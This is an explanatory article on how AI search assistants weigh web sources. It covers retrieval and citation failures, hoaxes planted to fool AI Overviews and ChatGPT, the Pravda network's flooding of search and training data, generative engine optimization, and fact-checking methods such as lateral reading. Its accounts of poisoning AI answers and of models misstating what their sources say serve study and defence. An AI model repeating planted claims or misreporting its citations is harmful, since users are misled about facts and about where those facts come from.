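# Teaching AI systems to judge the credibility of web sources

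## How an AI system answers from the web, and where credibility enters

AI systems that answer questions from the web search for pages, read them and write a single reply, usually with links. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, ChatGPT's search feature, and the "deep research" products that write long reports with references. The web contains court records and medical journals, but also satire, advertising, forum jokes and pages planted for machines to find. Source credibility is how far a source deserves to be believed on a given kind of claim. Teaching an AI system to judge credibility means getting it to give each page the weight it deserves. These systems have often failed to do so, most famously in 2024, when AI Overviews repeated jokes and satire as advice.

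### The parts of the system

An AI system that answers from the web is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and that writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers have two common ways of changing the model's behaviour after this first training. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the first model behind ChatGPT's search was a fine-tuned version of the company's general model GPT-4o. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The model gets better at whatever the score measures, which may leave out things that people care about.

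A language model on its own can only answer from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents for a question and the model writes its answer from them. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, point out that the sources a model learned from may differ from those it looks up, so a source can matter a great deal in training and hardly at all in retrieval, or the reverse. The simplest systems fetch documents once, while a search agent is a model that chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides when to stop and answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the work of such agents into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report.

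### One question, step by step

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on some immune cells.

The system first rewrites the question as search queries. ChatGPT might send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, follow up with "CHS-114 conference 2025" (CHS-114 is the code name of one such drug). Google's systems send several queries at once, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, becomes "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and other queries. The queries are meant to cover the topic, but their wording also affects which kinds of source come up. "Best herbicides" will tend to bring up shops and product reviews, while a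 query that names a registry of clinical trials will bring up that registry.

*DeepStress* (2026) tested search agents by deliberately worsening the documents they got back. DR-Tulu and agents built on GPT models named a particular site or outlet in their queries more often when the documents became less trustworthy, but less often when the documents became less relevant. Other agents hardly adapted.

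Next comes retrieval, the fetching of candidate pages. Many systems do it with a retriever, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and scores the pair by the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Retrievers are trained to place a question close to passages that match it in meaning and far from the rest. The training formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) measured the effect of this in 12 retrievers and rerankers (models that re-order a shortlist) that developers had built from general language models. The study gave each of these, and its parent model, the start of a factual passage and four continuations, one true and three with a small error. The parent models typically picked the true one 60–70% of the time. The retrievers mostly did so 25–35%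 of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the true continuations were reworded to resemble the query less, one retriever and one reranker were right on about 30% of the questions they had previously got right. This is a harsh test for tools that nobody built to check facts, and the models were fairly small, but the results show that a similarity score is a poor measure of whether a passage is true.

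A page can be very similar to a query without containing the answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of documents that differed in one feature at a time and found that well-known retrievers preferred short documents, early mentions, exact spellings and repeated names. When a decoy combined several of these features but lacked the answer, the retrievers preferred the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Such a retriever could therefore favor a junk page that repeats "CCR8 drug 2025" in its first lines.

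Commercial search engines take credibility into account when they rank the candidates. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes ranking systems designed to return information that is reliable as well as relevant, with a higher standard for questions about health and money. OpenAI states the same two aims for ChatGPT. Neither document gives the weights used in ranking, so outsiders have to infer them from the results.

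*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's ordinary results with AI Overviews and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model, using 11,500 queries from December 2025. On average, only 18% of the pages listed for a query by either ordinary search or AI Overviews appeared in both. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% with Gemini. Both AI systems also drew less on government and educational institutions than ordinary search did. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) similarly reports that fewer than half of AI Overview links were among the top ten ordinary results.

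A site's popularity doesn't determine how credible it is. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues could look up credibility ratings for about half of the sources, and the differences were small. Of the rated sources, 11.4% in AI Overviews had a medium or low rating, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search and 15.0% with Gemini. Access also limits which sources a system can choose, however it ranks them. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, all of which block the crawler that Google uses for this purpose.

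A language model receives text from the chosen pages alongside the question, and clues to a page's credibility can be lost before that text reaches it. People judge a site partly by its look, but *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) used bare text in its experiments because most leading models at the time could not take images. Current systems can also use a page's appearance, and Google's guide describes browser agents that analyse screenshots. Where a pipeline still passes on only extracted text, a "sponsored" banner or the masthead of a satirical paper may never reach the model. Nick Hagar, who studies AI and news at Northwestern University, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that a model "flattens everything into just one equal plane of source material" (*AI Versus Accuracy?*, 2026).

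In synthesis, the model writes its answer from what it has read. For the CCR8 question, a careful model would treat a company's press release about its own drug differently from a published trial, and would detect if five news articles all relied on that release. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents were less careful and favoured evidence they came across early or repeatedly.

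Ordinary training does not correct this. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on final answers rewards a correct answer whether the model weighed the conflicting pages or ignored the conflict. Google describes rewarding AI Mode, its conversational search, for statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the inputs. That comes closer, but a false page can still support a false statement.

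The system may also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that the evidence does not settle the question. Abstention matters most in a data void, a question on which the web holds little or no serious material, so that one odd page can dominate the results. Google limits AI Overviews on such searches and on some breaking news, and Grossman and colleagues saw them on only 8.1% of trending queries. One that did appear declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before the fight had taken place. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had made the claim.

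Finally, the system adds citations, which are links attached to its sentences. It needs a page that matches the sentence, and it may search for one late in the process. Google says that AI Mode can find further supporting pages while it is generating the response. A link therefore may not lead to the page that the sentence came from, and it doesn't show why the system chose that page over others.

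### Relevance, credibility, truth and support

A page is relevant if it relates to the question. Its source is credible if it deserves to be believed on the kind of claim it is making. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it. A citation supports a sentence if the sentence's claim appears on the linked page.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, imagine an assistant that tells a user, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Suppose that the real deadline is Monday, and that any of these pages might stand behind the link:

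| Page | Relevant? | Credible source? | Is what it says true? | Supports "Friday"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's notice, with the day mistyped as Friday | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An anonymous forum post that gives Monday | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A spam site that gives Friday | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A forum thread that guesses at Wednesday | Yes | No | No | No |
| The agency's up-to-date page about parking | No | Yes | Yes | No |

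A page that supports an on-topic sentence will nearly always be relevant. Otherwise the four can vary independently, so a system that checks one learns little about the others. The first row also shows that good judgment of sources will sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

People who test search engines have worked with these distinctions for years. In the 2020 Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, human assessors first recorded whether a page was useful for a question, such as whether gargling salt water can prevent COVID-19 (Clarke, Rizvi and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track*, 2020). If the page was useful, they noted the answer it gave, regardless of their own beliefs, and then judged its credibility. Under the guidelines, assessors were not to confuse credibility with usefulness, but they could count the correctness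 of the information towards credibility. Perhaps no one can fully separate correctness and credibility, since a record of being right is a large part of why a source deserves belief.

Cited pages are often relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. When the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is strict because it applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the link may not have been meant to cover. Both models are also older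 than the best models of late 2026.

Whether a source supports an answer is also a separate question from whether the source is credible. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 real questions from expert forums to ten models and graded 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of the citations, the answer distorted or invented what the source said, and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. A third fault, a clash between the page's purpose and the user's need, appeared in 5.1%. If the faults are independent, all three should occur together in about 0.42% of citations (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271), which matches the observed rate. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misreported its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

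One of their questions was about vitamin A in fish oil, and all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs and misreported them in 80–100% of citations. A reader could not have told from the answer itself whether it came with accurate citations to the NIH or inaccurate ones to marketing blogs.

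The suitability score grades only the type of publication, so it doesn't distinguish a careful blog from a careless one. The provider accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, and larger models or extra reasoning changed the score little. The 96% figure is a rough estimate because it is based on ten models from five companies, but it suggests that much of the selection happens in the search system, before the language model receives any sources. If so, training only the model would leave a good part of the problem unsolved.

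### From a list of links to a single answer

The order of a list of links affects what people read. Grossman and colleagues cite a figure of over 97% for the share of clicks that go to the first page of results. But the list still shows rival pages side by side with their publishers' names, and the reader makes the final judgment about them. An AI system drops some pages, prefers others and blends the rest into one even tone before it presents an answer, and the reader sees none of this. This happens often, since AI Overviews appeared on 51.5% of a representative sample of real users' queries.

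The answer may also sound better sourced than it is. Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 chatbot replies and found that 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably narrower, because their detector overcounts appeals to authority and the published records omit some sources.

Links to sources help the people who open them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing sources beside an AI answer made people more confident in their responses. Checking the sources made people better at telling when to rely on the answer, though some still relied on it too much. Many people don't check. In Hagar's interviews with twenty people who get news from AI, some scanned the citations for a name such as CNN and, often without clicking, assumed the answer was as trustworthy as the outlet. OpenAI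 tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, which leaves them with some of the work the product was supposed to save.

How a system weighs sources can change from one search to the next. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same moment, the two source lists from AI Overviews agreed less than the two from ordinary search. Small edits to the query, such as "what's" for "what is", changed both the sources and the wording of the answer. The weighing can also change for all users at once. In August 2026, Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within days, according to figures from the analytics company Promptwatch that Klonick and DiResta report, and OpenAI gave no public explanation. Klonick and DiResta write that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were not neutral gatekeepers either, but that a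 reader could at least see which institution had made the choice.

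## How satire, forum jokes and spam became AI answers

Most of the well-known mistakes in AI search involve one or more of five failures. A system misreads a page's genre when it takes a joke or satire as serious advice. It falls into a data void when it answers from the one odd page that covers a question. It treats an interested party as neutral when, for example, it repeats a company's praise of its own product as a finding. In circular sourcing, it counts pages that copied one another as independent confirmation. In deliberate flooding, someone publishes the same claims on so many sites that searches keep finding them.

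### Satire and jokes: rocks and glue

In May 2024, soon after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people began to share its stranger answers. Gruber (2024) recorded a reply to "how many rocks should i eat" that cited UC Berkeley geologists as recommending at least one small rock per day for the minerals and vitamins. The advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but Google had used a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geology software company (*Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day*, 2021). ResFrac had posted the article because its photo showed one of the company's advisers.

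Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* explains the error as satire in a data void. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and the AI Overview linked to one of the few websites that addressed it. So retrieval worked roughly as designed, and the failure was in synthesis and in the decision to answer at all. The reply also presented satire and sensible medical advice as rival opinions, adding that, according to some, pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine.

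A careful reader would have noticed that the article suggests hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream and ends with Americans going to hospital after trying to eat boulders. A link below the text leads to the original at The Onion. A reliability rating for the website would not have helped much, since the geology software company that runs it would probably rate well as a source on rocks.

In the other famous answer, AI Overviews responded to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" by suggesting adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced this to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user called "fucksmith", who wrote that the glue would "add a little unique flavor" and preferred Elmer's school glue. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* linked the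 answer to Google's annual payments to Reddit.

Cooks have written a great deal about pizza, so this was not a data void. Futurism pointed out that the top comment in the same thread had the real answer, too much sauce. The system picked the wrong comment from a useful page and failed to detect that it was a joke. Someone reading the thread could have used the username, the remark about flavor and the other replies to judge the comment.

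Google made more than a dozen technical changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humor, and limited user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. Limiting user-generated content can also exclude useful material, since Google says forums are often a great source of first-hand information. Google also warned that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including those showing answers about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

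### Data voids: a hot-dog contest and an oil company

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily one person could fill a data void. Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a little-visited personal website. It gave the results of an invented contest in South Dakota, with Germain in first place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The search consultant Lily Ray, who had given Germain the idea, quotes the BBC's fuller account in *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). In that account, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the story, while Anthropic's Claude did not. A single stunt is weak evidence that one assistant is generally more careful than another.

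A careful reader would have seen that the ranking's author was also its winner, and that no other site had reported the contest. A second hoax, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, had the same problem. During the interview, Scientific American's host entered the query and got an AI Overview describing two invented officers and naming their cities.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried the same trick and failed. She published an article naming herself champion of a later contest, but the AI system she was trying to influence still named Germain. Germain suspects this happened because several other pages had by then mentioned the South Dakota contest, including the BBC article that exposed it as a hoax. If so, the system counted an article debunking the claim as support for it.

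ProPublica described a more serious case in July 2026. Its reporters were investigating a Texas businessman when they found a website for one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The site described a business with more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs worldwide. When a reporter asked Google what the company was, an AI Overview presented it as genuine. Another AI Overview, for a search about an industry award, listed the company among "recent notable recipients".

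The reporters then checked details that a real multinational could hardly avoid leaving elsewhere:

- They searched for the executives and found no trace of them, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead.
- They looked up the Texas phone numbers and found them listed for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. None of the numbers worked.
- They looked up the domain, which someone had registered that year through a company that sells an AI website builder.
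- They read the page's source code and found a leftover message about requesting a missing feature "in your next prompt".

The company legally existed, so checking only the Texas business register would have made its website look more credible. ProPublica could not establish who had built the site or why. A lawyer for the businessman's refinery venture denied any connection with it, and the web host took the site down after the reporters asked about it. Google replied that high-quality information might not be available for uncommon search terms. That is true, but the system could have reported that everything it had found came from the company's own website.

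### Interested parties and generative engine optimization

Companies often publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. Germain points to a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list for about 44% of searches for the best of something. The system's mistake is to leave out who wrote the list. The product may be perfectly good, and many of these questions have plenty of independent reviews, so a lack of sources doesn't explain the mistake. A reader could see that the company had ranked itself first just by comparing the website's name with the name at the top of the list.

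An interested party can still be the best source on some things, such as a shop's website for its opening hours. A company's press release is good evidence of what the company claims, but poor evidence that its accounting software is better than its competitors'. Germain also found AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of a medical product and on sponsored content about personal finance.

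Generative engine optimization is the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI systems will cite or repeat it. It grew out of search engine optimization, which aims to make pages rank well in search results. Some of it is harmless, such as stating facts clearly on a page that people can find, but some is covert. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes a finding from a Cornell Tech preprint that a single planted comment can change what an AI system recommends.

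Fraudsters benefit from the same weakness. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. All three sometimes showed sites that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs. The chatbots recommended the site in 57% of the answers that showed one, and warned the shopper against it in only 9%. The results were worst for smaller brands, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

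### Circular sourcing

In 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news about search engines. It described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google, which had never happened, and cited two AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray knew that Google had not named its core updates in years and already had a search feature called Perspectives. Someone who didn't know this could have looked for an announcement from Google, the primary source for its own updates.

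Ray suspects that one AI-written article invented the update, other sites with automated writing systems copied it, and the copies then looked like confirmation. Ray did not trace the first article, so this is a guess. When Ray wrote about the update in 2026, ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews were still describing its supposed effects.

In January 2026 Ray planted her own fake article about a Google update, which the company had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews repeated the claim within a day and linked the pizza to the glue affair of 2024. ChatGPT repeated it too, but added that it did not match Google's formal communications. Ray deleted the article once other sites began to pick it up, though deleting an original does not remove the copies.

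ChatGPT's paid model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, searched more carefully when asked about a real update. It added the names of two specialists to its queries and restricted some searches to their pages. This avoids the copied blogs, as long as the model chooses the right specialists.

Sometimes the loop runs through a single company's products. *What did Elon change?* (2025) analyzed Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, Grok, and found 1,050 citations to conversations that people had had with Grok itself. One supports a claim about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, and the user in that conversation had begun by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Anyone who opens that link can see that Grok is citing itself. Circular sourcing is much harder to see in reworded blog posts, where a system has to compare the texts and their dates.

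### Deliberate flooding: the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that France's agency for detecting foreign online interference, VIGINUM, exposed in February 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites look independent of one another but mostly republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they have few human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of language models, a tactic often called "LLM grooming".

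Flooding can reach a model through its training data as well as through search. DFRLab, a research group that studies online influence campaigns, found content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It also saw signs that models had absorbed some of that content. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in notes that X users attach to posts. Through these links, the same material can reach an answer by way of more reputable sites.

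Researchers disagree about how well the tactic works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It had asked them about 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the disinformation and 8% linked to the network. Nearly all of those links came in reply to very specific questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The study concludes that data voids explain the problem better than grooming does. But it used only 13 prompts, and the two explanations are compatible, because someone who floods the web can also publish the only pages on a topic that other outlets haven't covered.

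*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a later study by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the disinformation risk of websites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Both models repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about 34% of all answers), and Claude in 28% (about 20% of all answers).

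One of GDI's questions was "Did Russia take control of Volnoye in Ukraine?" According to GDI, it had not. Mistral once answered "Yes" and named Russia's defense ministry as its source. In eight attempts, it gave four kinds of answer, from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude reported the ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found went back to the ministry and that it could not find independent confirmation. A careful reader would have noticed roughly the same thing, and that the ministry represents one side in the war.

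GDI had proposed a list of excluded sites as a possible solution, and tested one with 191 sites on Claude. Those sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

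An exclusion list for search also doesn't affect what a model has already learned, so developers have to filter the training data too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian-language material by topic. Removing a network because of who runs it and how it operates is easier to defend than removing a topic, since a topic filter can also remove honest reporting and views the developers dislike.

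### What Google's spam policy can reach

In May 2026 Google broadened the definition of spam in the first line of its spam policies. The definition already covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Search into ranking content highly, and it now includes attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google told Search Engine Roundtable (*Google*, 2026) that it wanted to make clear that the policies apply to all of Search. It began enforcing the reworded policies with a spam update in June.

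Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. Its spam policy bans "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether or not AI wrote them. It also names creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. The policy could therefore cover both AI-written blogs that copy one another and networks like Pravda. *Google Has Deployed A New AI Spam Detector Called SAFE* (Montti, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google introduced a system to detect AI-made spam. The system should help against mass production, but it can't determine whether a page is true, and Germain didn't need a content farm to write the hot-dog article.

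The policy has other limits:

- It applies to Google's own products. A page that Google removes may still appear in an assistant that uses another index.
- It targets deception and manipulation, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake or a satire like the one on ResFrac's website.
- A planted forum comment may break the rules, but Google has to recognize it first, and it can look just like a sincere recommendation.
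- A separate rule stops outsiders from borrowing the good ranking of a well-known site. It exempts forums and press-release services, and Google doesn't apply its manual penalties under this rule to results in the European Economic Area.
- Lowering a page's rank achieves little in a data void, where no better page is available to replace it.

The boundary between marketing and manipulation is also unclear. A company that publishes a list ranking itself first is advertising, but if it publishes fifty versions so that chatbots will repeat them, Google could reasonably call it spam. Schwartz warns that following some of the current advice on getting cited by AI systems may already break the rules.

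### Which failures still occur

The famous cases are hard to repeat because publicity changes the conditions. Companies adjust their systems, owners delete pages, and news stories supply the information that was missing. When reporters at Fortune (2024) searched for pizza, cheese and glue that June, no AI Overview appeared. The Brownsville website and Ray's pizza article are both offline. In November 2025, a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) described an informal re-run of two of NewsGuard's Pravda prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

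Models still fail in the same ways. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims both before and after it published articles correcting them, so filling an information void with accurate articles doesn't always help. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian propaganda group. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, while 52% refuted them directly.

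*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes the most recent planting experiment. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Most of the researchers' other topics did not get through. Current systems therefore resist some manipulation, but a determined person can still get around them.

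### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each of the five failures calls for a different check, and each check would miss some of the cases above.

| Failure | Remedy | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Genre missed | Find the original publisher and look for signs of a joke | The Brownsville website, which looked like any corporate site |
| Data void | Tell the user how thin the evidence is, or abstain | Glue on pizza, where good advice was plentiful |
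| Interested party taken as neutral | Name the party and look for an outside source | The rocks article, since ResFrac had nothing to gain from it |
| Circular sourcing | Go back to the primary source and count origins instead of pages | Glue on pizza, which came from a single original comment |
| Deliberate flooding | Identify who runs the sites, and keep them out of training data and search results | The hot-dog contest, which needed only one personal website |

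Some of these remedies also conflict with each other. A system that requires two sources before repeating a claim would have rejected the hot-dog contest on the first day but accepted the "Perspectives" update, which had two citations. A system that abstains whenever only one site covers a subject will avoid some hoaxes but also ignore a local newspaper that is first to report a real event.

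## Setting the standard: what fact-checkers do and how to write it down

Before developers can train a model to judge sources, someone has to write down what counts as a good judgment. Otherwise, each person who labels training examples will apply their own standard. Fact-checkers, journalists and Wikipedia's editors already have methods for deciding what to believe, and researchers have tested one of these, lateral reading, in experiments and classrooms.

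### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page soon after arriving and searching for what others have written about the people behind it. The name refers to the row of new tabs across the browser. A vertical reader stays on the page and judges it by its content and appearance.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University as they judged live websites. Participants thought aloud and could go anywhere online.

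One task used articles about bullying from two groups of doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians had a few hundred members and had split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used minimumwage.com, a site with arguments against raising wages. Its parent organization, the Employment Policies Institute, called itself a nonprofit research organization, but a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

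| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for describing the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Average score on minimumwage.com (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

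All ten fact-checkers considered the Academy's site more reliable than the College's. Five historians couldn't decide, and 60% of the students chose the College.

One fact-checker looked at the minimum wage article for six seconds before opening the "About" page and then the institute's own site. She found nothing useful there, so she searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying, which called the institute a front group. To check this, she followed the entry's citation to a radio story about a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign of a separate office. All this took her a little over two minutes.

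The historians were skilled readers, but seven of the ten mentioned the references at the bottom of the College's article, mostly as a reason to trust it. Anyone can list real journals under a misleading article. Language models can make a similar mistake. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models one source that disagreed with three others. Adding statistics to that source's claim made models more likely to favor it, and impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones.

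Lateral reading also requires some skill at searching. One historian typed the site's name with a space in it and got a page of results from the organization she was trying to investigate. An AI system could likewise run several searches and read only what a company has written about itself.

The experiment was small. Both tasks involved groups whose names or descriptions hid something important, which is the kind of problem lateral reading suits best. The results are weaker evidence of how well the method would catch an honest mistake in a reputable newspaper. The researchers also decided which conclusions counted as correct, including those about a politically contested group.

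### From SIFT to Wikipedia's source ratings

Mike Caulfield, who teaches digital literacy, turned this practice into four steps. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, describes them as follows:

- **Stop.** Ask whether you know the source and its reputation before reading or sharing. Stop again if the checking has wandered away from your purpose.
- **Investigate the source.** Find out its expertise and agenda. A reader should know that the dairy industry made a video about the benefits of milk, though the video may still be accurate.
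- **Find better coverage.** If a group called Save the Koalas announces that koalas are extinct, look for the best reporting on koalas instead of studying the group.
- **Trace the claim to its original context.** Open the research paper, the full video or the complete quotation and compare it with the version you saw.

Caulfield designed SIFT to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. According to *SIFT*, a history of the method, Caulfield argued that these checklists grew out of the criteria libraries use to choose material for their collections. On the open web, a front group can pass most of their checks with a recent date, a doctor's name, a list of references and a bland mission statement.

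The last step is to find the primary source, meaning the document, record or witness that the claim came from. It is the best evidence of what someone said or recorded, but that person may still be wrong or lying.

Many journalists also follow a two-source rule and hold back a claim until a second source confirms it. The second source must have learned the information separately, or claims like the invented "Perspectives" update would pass.

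The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute in Florida, includes a version of this rule in its code of principles. Fact-checkers who sign it agree to check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They also agree to use primary sources where they can and to disclose any interests that might affect a source's accuracy. The code's five commitments cover fairness to all political sides, openness about sources, funding and methods, and honest corrections. A labeller could look for most of these in any publisher.

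Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources that they have repeatedly argued about. They rate each one as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and often rate parts of the same source separately. They consider *Rolling Stone* reliable on music and film, but consider its political coverage since 2011 unreliable. They also rate *Forbes* staff articles separately from posts by outside contributors. The editors accept a company's website as a source for basic facts about the company. For medical claims, they prefer reviews of the research to single studies or news reports. The list doesn't cover pages that nobody has argued about, such as a reporter's personal website.

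### Whether people can learn these methods

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested lessons based on the fact-checkers' methods in an urban school district. Teachers gave 271 high school students six one-hour lessons over three months, while 228 others had their regular classes. The lessons were part of a required government course at the district's six high schools, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online content than those who didn't. A member of the team wrote in Education Week (2023) that these students had "nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices" compared with their peers, though their scores could still be low if they started very low.

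The same article mentions a Canadian study in which students used fact-checking techniques six times as often after seven hours of teaching. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes a course that 2,278 students took. Using a technique more often is a good sign, but it doesn't show that students reached the right conclusions.

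*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies with a total of 17,120 participants. On average, taught groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than comparison groups, which would put a typical taught student ahead of about 66% of the comparison group. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55, compared with 0.35–0.42 for three other approaches, but the margins of error overlap, so its lead is uncertain. Results varied so much that the effect expected in a new study ranged from −0.33 to 1.17, which means some courses may do no good.

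Fendt and colleagues consider publication bias unlikely, but one of their checks gives some reason to doubt this. About 51% of the effects they collected were statistically significant, whereas they estimated that only 16% would be if every study were counted. Across all four approaches, the average effect was 0.51 on how people searched but only 0.29 on how well they judged credibility. If models learn in a similar way, rewarding a model for searching more may not improve its judgments, so developers would need to score the judgments too.

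### A rubric for labellers and models

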